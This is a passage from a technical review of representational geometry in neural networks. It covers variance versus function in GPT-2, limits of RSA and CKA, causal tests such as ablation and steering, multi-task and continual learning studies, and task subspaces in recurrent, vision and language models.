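In language models, the directions with the most variance can matter little for predictions. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model whose small version has 768 units per layer. Two directions carry 90% of the variance in that layer, but removing the variation along them left predictions on a test passage almost unchanged. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269.

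Quemy also pushed the activity by a fixed distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. The average change was 6.0 nats (a unit of information) for directions chosen for their effect on the output, 0.56 for random directions, and only 0.12 for the highest-variance directions. This comparison is a little unfair to the highest-variance directions, because a push of fixed size is small compared with the natural variation along them, but the deletion result does not have that problem.

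GPT-2 is an extreme case, though. In the last layers of models from the Pythia and Qwen families, variance was spread much more widely, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for the output. Researchers therefore have to check, for each model and layer, how well a direction's variance indicates its effect on the output.

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* distinguishes recurrent networks whose main activity lies along the output directions from those whose main activity is oblique to them. The size of the readout weights before training determines which kind develops. The oblique kind arises from the need to keep recurrent activity stable and has no counterpart in feedforward networks, so the problem may be worse in recurrent circuits than in the small feedforward simulations.

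### Computing on encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how little a system's representations can reveal about its computations. This method encrypts data so that someone without the key can still compute with it, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as computing on the original data.

A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 is simple enough to work through. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a small random number r and a large random number q, and send

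m + 2r + pq

To decrypt, divide by p and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With p = 101, a 1 might become 714 or 1,223, with remainders of 7 and 11. Adding these two encrypted 1s gives 1,937, whose remainder of 18 decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying them gives 873,222, whose remainder of 77 decrypts to 1, their AND. Any logical function can be built from such steps, as long as the remainders stay below p.

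You can learn almost nothing about the bits from the distances between the encrypted numbers. A 0 might be encrypted as 709, which is 5 away from the first encrypted 1, while the two encrypted 1s are 509 apart. An RDM would mostly reflect the random numbers q.

The example proves that a system can compute systematically with variables that no simple decoder would find, but it is not evidence that trained networks do so. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

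### The same distances from differently organised units

Even when geometry captures everything a linear readout could use, it does not show how the units divide the work. The four-unit network from the first section has the same RDM as this three-unit code, which a second hidden layer could compute from it:

| Context and answer | Four units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| A, +1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
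| A, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B, +1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Every pair of patterns has a squared distance of 2 in both codes, so the codes are identical under RSA and CKA. In the four-unit network, silencing any one unit harms performance in only one context. In the three-unit code, the first unit alone is enough to determine the answer, and if the readout relies on it, silencing it harms performance in both contexts.

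Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, created this kind of difference by training a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits, with and without an extra penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. To compare how the units were organised, they treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and measured how well the distances within one set of units could be matched to those in another.

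| Similarity to networks without the penalty | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Accuracy stayed close to 98.5% in both groups. The specialised networks did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits (28% correct against 32%), but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. RSA and CKA were somewhat sensitive to the penalty, dropping to about 0.90 and 0.94 respectively when it was five times as strong. The penalty also changed how sharply units were tuned and how they were connected, so Bertram and colleagues could not attribute the difference in robustness to the organisation of the units alone.

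Their critique has limited force against claims about compression, because those claims concern distances between the activity patterns for different inputs and stay true regardless of what each unit contributes. But claims that a network has separate groups of units for its two contexts need evidence about the units.

### Identical activity, different learning

Geometry also cannot determine how a network will change when it learns something new. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved this for the output weights. On each example, gradient descent changes these weights by an amount proportional to the hidden activity h multiplied by the output error e. The inner product of the updates for two examples is therefore

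(h · h′)(e · e′)

RSA and CKA depend only on activity. If two tasks use the same hidden layer but have no labels in common, and each task's errors involve only its own labels, then the dot product of their error vectors, e · e′, is always zero. The updates are therefore perpendicular even though the hidden patterns are identical, so no measure computed from activity alone can predict whether training on one task will help with the other.

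Sweeney found a practical case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Each prompt ended with "The answer is", and only the required answer words changed, for example from Yes/No to True/False, so the hidden activity before the answer was the same. But the benefit of training with one pair of words for learning another varied sharply. Selection based on activity alone picked the best training pair 20% of the time, which is chance. A measure that also used the errors picked it 67% of the time.

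Across 100 ordinary text domains, however, activity alone did about as well as the combined measure (46% for both). The proof covers only the output weights, and it shows that identical geometry can accompany different learning, but not that it usually does.

### Would a better metric help?

One reply is that researchers worry too much about the metric. In the vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski, the choice of categories changed the results more than the choice among RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance. These measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Without the untrained and other control models, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

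Grouping the inputs more coarsely also favoured weak models. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Model rankings were otherwise fairly stable, but two random selections of five categories gave rankings of the trained and spectral representations that correlated at only 0.31. Rankings may be similarly unreliable for tasks with as few conditions as the running example. If an experimenter used only stimuli with a = b, no distance would isolate the irrelevant feature, regardless of the metric used afterwards.

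This reply does not answer the main objection. All three measures weight directions by their variance, so their agreement cannot show that a direction's variance reflects how much the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that changing the metric would be enough, because ignoring variance would give every noisy direction the same importance as the useful ones.

Yamins and Nayebi offer a more ambitious reply. They argue that sufficiently hard tasks leave networks little freedom in how to solve them. They call a ReLU unit "used" if the inputs switch it on and off and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. Suppose the activity of two networks matches up to a linear map and a constant shift, both in one layer and in the next. A used unit bends the next layer's activity at the point where it switches on, and a linear map cannot remove that bend. The bends in the two networks must coincide,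 so their used units must match one to one, apart from scale.

If the task requires at least m used units in a layer of width d, the theorem guarantees that a fraction m/d of the units match. Four units are enough for the binary context-dependent task, so m is at most 4, and in a layer of 100 units the guarantee covers at most 4% of them. The guarantee is weakest for the small tasks on which researchers have studied lazy and rich learning most closely, so Yamins and Nayebi recommend harder, more natural tasks.

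Their stronger theorem shows that agreement in the final layer implies agreement in the earlier ones. It assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that their weights avoid certain exceptional settings. Whether brains and trained networks meet these conditions is an open question.

They also concede part of the case against RSA and CKA. In their analysis, the task determines only a core of the similarity matrix, and the remainder can dominate the raw scores. Redundant copies of units are one source of this remainder. If the four-unit network had nine copies of each "a" unit, each with a ninth of the original readout weight, its output would be unchanged. But the squared distance between the two patterns in context A would rise from 2 to 18, while the distance in context B would stay at 2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*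 (2026) finds that such function-preserving changes can alter geometry substantially.

Noise may limit how much representations can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows that networks whose function must survive noise in their weights have to use task-specific representations. Similar geometry in two systems may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness, since computing the same function would not by itself make their geometry similar.

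### What causal tests add

A causal test changes the hidden activity and measures the effect on the output. Ablation silences units, projection removes all variation within a chosen subspace, and steering adds activity along a chosen axis.

Lampinen and colleagues steered their two-feature network by changing its hidden activity. For each feature, they subtracted the hidden pattern predicted when the feature was absent from the one predicted when it was present, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input. The answer about the other feature changed only when the push along the hard feature's axis was extremely large. The hard feature's axis completely controlled one of the two outputs, although it carried only about 5% of the variance, and it needed a smaller push because its variance was lower.

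Projecting out a subspace can show a similar division between tasks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), removing a motion subspace reduced performance on the motion task to 0.51 and left the colour task at 0.84. Removing a colour subspace gave 0.85 on motion and 0.56 on colour. The remaining dimensions still contained shared or redundant task information, so the two subspaces did not account for the whole computation.

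*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) is the study closest to the running task. Earlier analyses had looked for axes along which activity correlates with colour or motion, and found that the irrelevant feature was hardly suppressed. Langdon and Engel instead fitted a small circuit to a trained recurrent network of 50 units. The circuit's eight nodes represented the two contexts, the two values of each feature and the two choices, and it had to reproduce both the network's activity and its choices. The fitted circuit captured 96% of the variance in the activity, and each context node inhibited the nodes for the feature that was irrelevant in that context.

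A good fit alone would not prove that the network works this way. Langdon and Engel therefore translated changes in single connections of the small circuit into changes in the full network's weights, and confirmed that behaviour changed as the circuit predicted. They concluded that correlation-based methods are biased towards activity that does not affect behaviour. An irrelevant feature can be easy to find along one axis while the network suppresses it along the axis that drives the choice.

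Causal tests have their own traps. Researchers often search for the direction whose manipulation changes the output most. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) works out what this does in a simple case, where m is the average difference in activity between two kinds of input, w is the readout direction, and θ is the angle between them. The best single direction lies halfway between m and w. Swapping the activity along it alone changes the output by

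½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times as much as swapping the entire pattern. That is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees. The search picks out a part of the difference whose effect the rest would normally cancel. Using the direction of m itself, as in the steering experiment above, avoids the inflation.

Another weakness is that if researchers pick directions with PCA or regression, a causal test can confirm that those directions matter but not that they are the only ones that do. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong push along one direction can overwhelm contributions from others, which then seem unimportant. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers notice any behaviour that the directions they have found don't explain.

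### Which claims about compression need a causal test

The claim that training shrank the distances caused by the irrelevant feature is about geometry, so suitable baselines are enough to support it without a causal test.

If compression is complete, so that changing the irrelevant feature leaves the hidden pattern exactly the same, later layers cannot respond to that feature unless a connection bypasses the layer. This holds for the inputs tested, whatever the readout weights are. Noisy recordings of only some of the neurons in a brain area cannot establish that the distance is exactly zero, so they do not support the same conclusion.

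Partial compression is much weaker evidence about whether a feature is used. If two hidden patterns are a distance d apart, a readout with a weight vector of length L can differ between them by at most L·d. If the weights are known, this bound can rule out a large effect without any intervention. Without them, a small remaining distance doesn't prove that the feature has stopped mattering. The hard feature in the two-feature network controlled an output while accounting for about 5% of the variance.

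A lack of compression also doesn't mean that the irrelevant feature interferes. In the random layer, that feature moves the activity as far as the relevant one does, yet the readout is always correct because the effects of b and context × b cancel in context A.

The claim that a network keeps the irrelevant feature out of its answer by compressing it needs a causal test. Silencing experiments by Flesch and colleagues supported the gating mechanism in rich networks, but restoring the missing feature would be a more direct test. In the four-unit network, when a = +1 and b = −1 in context A, adding the activity that b = −1 evokes in context B lowers the output from 1 to 0, so this network depends on keeping b out.

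## How the number and similarity of tasks change the code

Perpendicular axes suit the context-dependent task because its two rules require different values of the single output whenever a and b differ. If the network had one output for a and another for b, this conflict would disappear. The network could then ignore the cue, and a hidden layer with a on one axis and b on another would serve both tasks. Compressing either feature would ruin one of them. The best code therefore depends on what the tasks share and where they conflict. Whether the network learns them together or one after another also matters.

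### Many classifications of the same variables

Johnston and Fusi gave networks many outputs that depend on the same five latent variables, the underlying quantities that determine a stimulus. The networks received these variables only through the scrambled code described earlier, which has a participation ratio of about 190.

Each of the P tasks splits the five-dimensional space of latent variables in two with a random flat boundary through the centre. Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each value of P and examined the 50-unit layer just before the outputs.

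With one task, activity in that layer collapsed onto a line. With two, it mostly filled a plane that encoded two combinations of the latent variables. With ten, it recovered most of the original five-dimensional arrangement, and a readout using this activity could learn a new classification from few examples almost as well as one using the latent variables themselves.

They measured transfer to the untrained half of the latent space with the same two tests, a version of CCGP and the stricter linear regression. The number of tasks needed to pass each test depended on the feedback the tasks gave.

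| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% transfer | Tasks needed for regression r² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Classes of unequal size | 9 | 9 |
| Each example has the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |
| Each task applies in only half of the space | 14 | 14 |

### Why five variables need at least five tasks

Let r be the hidden pattern for latent variables x, W the readout weights, and A a matrix with one row per task, each row a direction perpendicular to that task's boundary. The correct answers are sign(Ax). With a linear output and squared error, gradient descent pushes the hidden pattern by an amount proportional to

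Wᵀ(sign(Ax) − Wr)

Every push is a combination of the P rows of W. With one task, W has only one row, so every push is along that row and the activity stretches into a line.

More tasks add more directions, but the answers overlap. If the rows of A have unit length, the correlation between the answers to tasks i and j is

1 − (2/π) arccos(Aᵢ·Aⱼ) ≈ (2/π) Aᵢ·Aⱼ

The table of dot products on the right has a rank of at most five, however many tasks there are. Training therefore mainly strengthens about min(P, D) dimensions of the hidden activity, where D is the number of latent variables. Once P reaches D, these dimensions can represent all the variables and little else. The approximation is loose, since a linear function of the variables explains only 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in one task's answers. But the other 36% differs between tasks and is spread thinly over many directions.

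If we write the answers as +1 and −1, the squared distance between the answer patterns of two stimuli is four times the number of boundaries that pass between them. A random boundary is more likely to separate two stimuli when the angle between them at the centre is wider, so the answers alone put similar stimuli close together. The answers contain no information about distance from the centre, because x and 2x have the same answers. The high regression scores therefore mean that the hidden layer kept some information that the feedback did not supply.

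Networks with layers as wide as the input also developed codes that transferred, so the network's narrowing from 250 units to 50, which might have forced the compression, was not necessary for transfer. The choice of tasks matters more than layer width. Johnston and Fusi also used grid tasks, which divide the latent space into cells and assign each cell to a class at random. The answers to two flat-boundary tasks typically have a correlation of about 0.31 in absolute value, compared with 0.18 for grid tasks with 32 cells and 0.06 for those with 243. Because the answers to different grid tasks are almost unrelated, P grid tasks need roughly P dimensions, and networks trained only on them did not recover the latent variables. Networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks still had strongly transferable codes after more than 45 grid tasks were added.

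### Confidence reveals position

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, turned the argument into a theorem about networks that gather noisy evidence over time. The network receives t noisy samples of a point with D coordinates and reports, for each task, the probability that the point lies on the positive side of a boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of that probability is

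Φ(√t · distance / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the distance runs from the boundary to the average of the samples. The formula also works backwards. With σ = 0.2 and t = 20, a reported probability of 84% means that the average is about 0.04 from the boundary, and 98% means about 0.09.

A point's distances from D independent task boundaries determine its position in D dimensions. Any network that outputs the best probabilities for at least D such tasks must therefore contain an estimate of that position, whatever its architecture. If the outputs are sigmoid (S-shaped) functions of weighted sums of hidden activity, those sums are nearly proportional to the distances, so a linear readout can recover the estimate. The theorem also guarantees that the coordinates' axes become perpendicular when random tasks far outnumber coordinates.

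Noise is essential to the proof. Without it, every correct probability is 0 or 1 and shows only which side of the boundary the point is on. In the experiments, recurrent networks trained without noise did not develop the two-dimensional sheet of stable states that the networks trained with noise used to store the point. Extra noise during training also improved transfer. Networks with three tasks and more noise matched networks with about twelve tasks, although their training accuracy fell to the low 90s.

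Vafidis and colleagues passed two coordinates through a fixed random network, then trained recurrent networks on the scrambled result. Decoders trained on three quadrants predicted the coordinates in the fourth with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when trained on all four. In the recurrent networks, the axes of the two coordinates became perpendicular only when there were many more tasks than coordinates. In transformers based on GPT-2, the axes were already perpendicular when there were as many tasks as coordinates. From that point on, transformers also transferred almost perfectly, whereas recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many coordinates. The theorem does not explain this advantage, since it applies equally to both architectures.

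Vafidis and colleagues suggest that context-dependent training usually fails to produce transferable codes because the tasks do not constrain the hidden layer simultaneously. Johnston and Fusi's results suggest a narrower reason, which is that the context-dependent network lacks a separate output for each task. Their networks had separate outputs and still developed transferable codes when each example included the answer to only one task, though they needed more tasks to do so.

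### Two kinds of similarity in sequential learning

When a network learns two tasks in sequence, training on the second can overwrite what it learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two tasks can resemble each other in the input features they use or in how they turn those features into answers. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separated these two kinds of similarity and found that, when tasks depend on similar features, intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting.

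Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived formulas for both effects in a linear network. A few latent variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. Let ρₐ be the correlation between the two tasks' input features and ρ_b the correlation between their readouts. If the inputs have many more dimensions than the latent variables, the average scores are

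transfer = ρₐ(2ρ_b − ρₐ)

retention = 1 − ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1)

Transfer measures performance on the second task before any training on it, and retention measures performance on the first task after training on the second. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse than an untrained network. Hiratani also considered gating, in which each task uses only a random fraction α of the input units. Gating replaces ρₐ with αρₐ in both formulas.

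| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention | Transfer, half the units gated off | Retention, half the units gated off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Familiar features with unrelated readouts are the worst case because the network's responses are strong but wrong. Unfamiliar features do no harm, but they give no initial advantage on the second task. In these formulas, forgetting also peaks at intermediate similarity, but the peak is small. With identical readouts, retention is lowest at ρₐ = 0.5, where it is still 0.94.

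Gating protects the first task whenever the readouts conflict, but reduces transfer when the tasks are nearly the same. Hiratani found that this trade-off can be avoided with a penalty on weight changes, scaled by how strongly each combination of weights affects the first task's outputs. The penalty preserved the first task perfectly without reducing transfer. A version that treats every weight separately needs less computation but was much less robust.

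### People and networks on the same tasks

*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared 305 people with 305 networks. In task A, each participant learned where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location was its summer location plus a fixed angle, called the rule. Participants then learned six new plants in task B, with no announcement that the task had changed. The rule in task B was the same as in task A (Same), shifted by 30° (Near) or shifted by 180° (Far). Finally, participants returned to task A's plants, with no feedback on winter locations.

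Each network received the same plants, rules, order and feedback as one participant, but went through each task's sequence 100 times. It had a separate input for every plant, 50 linear hidden units, and four outputs for the sine and cosine of the two locations. The two tasks shared no inputs, so any overlap had to arise in the hidden layer.

Holton and colleagues measured that overlap by finding the plane in which each task's hidden patterns varied most, then reporting the smallest principal angle between the two planes. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the planes, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one in each plane, so 90° means the planes are completely perpendicular, but 0° guarantees only one shared direction. The measure also does not detect compression.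 In the running example, the grid and parallel geometries both give 0° between contexts, and only the orthogonal geometry gives 90°.

| Condition | Shift in rule | Angle between planes of correct outputs | Angle between hidden planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Near | 30° | 15° | 0° |
| Far | 180° | 90° | 90° |

The third column follows from the task. For a plant at summer angle s under rule r, the correct outputs are the cosines and sines of s and s + r. As s varies, these outputs trace a circle in a plane of the four-dimensional output space, and shifting the rule by δ tilts this plane by δ/2.

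This explains much of what the networks did. In the Far condition, the outputs that task B requires are perpendicular to every output the old readout can produce. Averaged over the two seasons, the error therefore sends almost no gradient through the old hidden plane, and the network has to build a new plane from its very small starting weights. Learning stalled at first, the number of hidden components doubled, and the networks fully retained task A. In the Near condition, the old plane was close enough to reuse, so learning was fast. But learning also turned the shared readout towards rule B, and the networks then applied rule B to the plants of task A.

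People showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Their accuracy at the switch to task B fell most in the Far condition. Among those who had learned task B, the estimated probability of using task B's rule at the retest was 8 to 31 percentage points higher in the Near condition than in the Far condition (95% confidence interval).

### Lumpers and splitters

The Near average combines two kinds of participant. Of the 80 people included in the retest analysis, 38 used rule B for task A's plants and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, and modelled them with rich and lazy networks respectively. The two kinds of network differed only in the scale of their initial hidden weights; the readout weights always started small.

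| Near condition | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the switch to B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The rich networks' drop of 0.17 equals the loss from applying the old rule exactly, because a 30° error is a sixth of the largest possible error. Lumpers extended a rule better but remembered individual summer locations worse, so they were not simply paying more attention. They were also worse at recalling whether a plant first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (75.5% correct versus 90.2%).

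At the retest, the probability of using rule B was 1.0 for rich networks and 0.20 for lazy ones, and the principal angles were 0.49° and 75.10°, respectively. Two random planes in a 50-dimensional space have a smallest principal angle of about 75° on average, so the lazy networks most likely kept a separation that was there before training rather than learning to separate similar tasks.

The match between people and networks is behavioural, since Holton and colleagues had no brain recordings. Starting weight scale also has no direct biological counterpart. They tested other networks that used replay of old examples, penalties on changing important weights, or separate modules. None resembled the splitters as closely as the lazy networks did, because splitters avoided interference but also generalised poorly within a task.

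### When separate modules help

Another option is to build the separation into the architecture. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the plant task, and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reported the same line of work with more controls. Both papers compared a single recurrent network of 50 tanh units with two modules of 25 units, one per task, that shared a readout. They used the 305 schedules from the human experiment at five starting scales, from 0.001 to 2, for about 3,050 networks in total.

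The two architectures performed similarly at large starting scales. At small scales, the single network's hidden activity became low-dimensional, and task B increasingly overwrote task A. The modular network had little interference at any scale. Modules therefore helped mainly where rich learning would otherwise have put both tasks in the same few dimensions.

The wiring guarantees much of this protection. While the network learns task B, module A receives no input and has zero activity, so neither its weights nor its readout weights can change. The tasks share no trained weights except a constant in the output, so the network also has almost no way to transfer a rule between them.

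Korte and colleagues also report that the angle between the modular network's task subspaces grew as the tasks became less similar. The subspaces were aligned in the Same condition, at an intermediate angle in Near and widely separated in Far. This is hard to reconcile with the architecture they describe. If each task activates only its own module, the two tasks use different units and their subspaces must be at 90° in every condition. The main text and the appendix also differ on how the patterns were grouped and on whether the reported angle is the largest or the smallest between the subspaces. The claim that modules produce a graded geometry depends on these angles, but the behavioural results do not.

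The two setups had the same number of hidden units, but the single network had 1,250 more recurrent weights. Changing the module size from 6 to 50 units did not alter the pattern. Sending every input to both modules weakened the benefit, so both the input routing and the separation of recurrent connections contributed to it.

At the smallest scales, the single networks lost the most accuracy on task A in the Far condition, where the linear networks of Holton and colleagues had lost none. Part of this comes from the accuracy measure, because using rule B by mistake produces an error of 180° in Far and only 30° in Near. But the linear networks did not use rule B at all in the Far condition, so the tanh units, the recurrent connections or the scaling of the weights probably matter too.

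### Similar tasks learned together

Similarity can also slow learning when the tasks alternate. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, asked 54 people to predict whether each of two seeds would grow. For one seed the answer depended on amounts of water and sunlight, and for the other on horizontal and vertical position. Half the participants learned the same pattern of answers for both seeds, and the other half learned a flipped pattern for the second.

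Participants with matching patterns did worse in training, with 60.4% correct against 66.6%. The difference was no longer significant in the test that followed.

Menghi and colleagues then varied how much the two tasks' input features overlapped in a small network. When the features lay along perpendicular directions, the network learned matching and flipped patterns equally easily. When the directions partly overlapped, it took longer to learn matching patterns than flipped ones, as people had. When both tasks used identical features, it learned matching patterns much faster, because it could treat the two tasks as one without using the cue.

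Menghi and colleagues suggest that similarity hurt early learning in their study but helped in the plant experiment possibly because they alternated the tasks instead of teaching them in blocks. The displays also differed. Their participants saw both sets of features on every trial and had to ignore one, whereas the plant task showed one plant at a time, with no irrelevant feature to ignore.

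## Task subspaces in recurrent networks, vision models and transformers

The rich blob networks compressed the irrelevant feature, put the two tasks on perpendicular axes and gave many units a role in only one task. These three properties are easy to confuse because they appeared together, but most studies of larger networks test only one or two of them. Three small codes for the context-dependent task show how the properties can occur without one another.

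| Code | Activity in context A | Activity in context B | Perpendicular tasks | Irrelevant feature compressed | Specialised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | (a, b, 0, 0) | (0, 0, a, b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared answer axis | (a, 0) | (b, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| Rotated axes | (a, a) | (b, −b) | Yes | Yes | No |

If two tasks use entirely separate units, their subspaces must be perpendicular. This is the only case in the table where one property guarantees another. A network with separate copies keeps the tasks apart without discarding anything. When the axes are rotated, every unit responds in both contexts, so single-unit recordings would not show the separation.

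### Units, rotations and linear maps

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* defines three levels of modularity by the transformation needed to separate two tasks in a network's activity. The unit level requires only sorting the units into groups. The orthogonal level requires a rotation, and the linear level requires an invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space up to a set limit. Each level includes the one before it.

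The linear level is a much weaker claim than perpendicular subspaces. Suppose a network encodes a and b along directions 60 degrees apart. Deleting an axis removes a feature completely only if the axis points along that feature's direction. A rotation can't align an axis with each feature, because rotated axes stay perpendicular, but a linear map can first pull the two directions apart to 90 degrees. The ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest is its condition number, which must be at least cot(θ/2) for directions an angle θ apart. That minimum is about 1.7 at 60 degrees, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. Without a limit on the condition number, any two directions that don't lie on the same line would count as separate modules.

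To find the subspaces in a recurrent network, the researchers trained the map together with two linear readouts, one for task A that used one block of the transformed coordinates and one for task B that used a different block. The remaining coordinates held everything else. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, mapped the activity back and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their score is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses (on the task whose block was set to zero) minus the larger of the two unintended losses (on the other task), or zero if the result is negative.

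The closest match to the running example is a network of 256 tanh units that reports either motion or colour, depending on a cue. The intact network was 87.2% accurate on both tasks and guessing gives 50%, so the score could hardly exceed 0.37. Deleting either subspace mainly reduced accuracy on the corresponding task, which gives a score of about 0.28.

Only the linear map achieved this. Groups of units and rotations both scored close to zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The networks therefore had separable subspaces for motion and colour, but not perpendicular ones.

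Regression found one axis that predicted the strength of the motion and another that predicted the strength of the colour (R² of 0.77 and 0.76). Deleting either axis changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the regression alone would have been misleading. The axes were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.03, but this is unremarkable because two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude.

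The researchers also trained networks on 11 tasks at once. They compared two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. One set of networks used softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Units | Groups of units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

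In the tanh networks, a search for specialised units would have found no modules, but a rotation revealed some. Tasks that shared a computation, however, did not separate at any level. In one such pair, both tasks required comparing two stimuli, but one also required ignoring a second set of inputs. The best score with a linear map for these pairs was 0.05 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks. Learning many tasks therefore doesn't by itself give each task its own subspace.

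### Content and style, grammar and meaning

In pre-trained vision and language models, the same study looked for subspaces that separate two kinds of information rather than two tasks. For vision models, the map had to place stylised versions of the same photograph close together in a content subspace, and different scenes in the same style close together in a style subspace. The test set contained each of 100 scenes in each of 100 styles, so each picture shared its style with 99 others.

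In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the researchers counted how many of a picture's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style. With a linear map, the count was 16.1 times as high in the style subspace as in the content subspace, compared with 7.2 times with a rotation and 1.1 times with groups of units. The ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0, respectively. Results were similar in several other architectures, but in ResNets no ratio exceeded 1.3, even with a linear map.

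In language models, the two kinds of information were a sentence's grammatical structure and its meaning. In Pythia-410M, the grammar subspace was better than the meaning subspace at finding a sentence with the same structure. The difference, as a share of the grammar subspace's accuracy, was 0.33 with groups of units, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. The meaning subspace's advantage in finding a sentence with the same meaning was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. Perpendicular subspaces, which the rotation produces, therefore explain most of the separation in this model.

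The study's causal evidence comes only from the recurrent networks. The vision and language experiments measured retrieval and did not test what the model could no longer do after a subspace was deleted, although the abstract describes their results as dissociations under ablation.

A flexible map might also create modules that aren't in the network. The researchers tested this in the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels likewise removed the effect in Swin-Base. These controls show that the map needs existing structure, but they don't show that training produced it. Testing that would require running the same search in an untrained copy of each network.

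Some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers around 10,000. If there were only two directions, a map like this would be separating directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. In a large layer, the same number can also come from rescaling directions unrelated to either subspace. Maps with much less stretching also separated content from style.

The vision results hint that models don't always compress away differences their task doesn't need. Many of these models learned to name objects, for which artistic style should matter little, yet style was still easy to recover near the output. However, style includes texture, which can help identify an object, and successful retrieval doesn't show how much the distances due to style have shrunk.

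### Parts shared between tasks

A network may not separate tasks that share a computation, because it reuses one mechanism for both. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for such mechanisms by studying a recurrent network's fixed points, the activity patterns that stay constant while the input is constant. They define a dynamical motif as the fixed points that perform one job, together with how nearby activity moves towards or away from them. For example, a network can remember a direction by settling at one point on a ring of fixed points.

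One network learned to respond in a remembered direction on some trials and in the opposite direction on others. It used the same ring for both tasks. As the cue changed gradually from one task to the other, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up. Networks almost ten times larger, with no noise, also shared motifs between tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

In networks trained on 15 tasks, similar tasks started from nearby activity patterns and used overlapping subspaces, while the activity for unrelated tasks barely overlapped. Silencing a group of units mostly harmed the tasks that used a particular motif. For example, one group mattered only for delayed responses. This organisation was much more similar across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so it did not come from the inputs and architecture alone.

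Sharing motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues froze a trained network and adjusted only the input weights for a new task's cue. A network pretrained on two tasks that contained the necessary motifs learned the new task about as fast as one pretrained on all 14 other tasks. When pretraining left out one of the motifs, learning was slower and less reliable.

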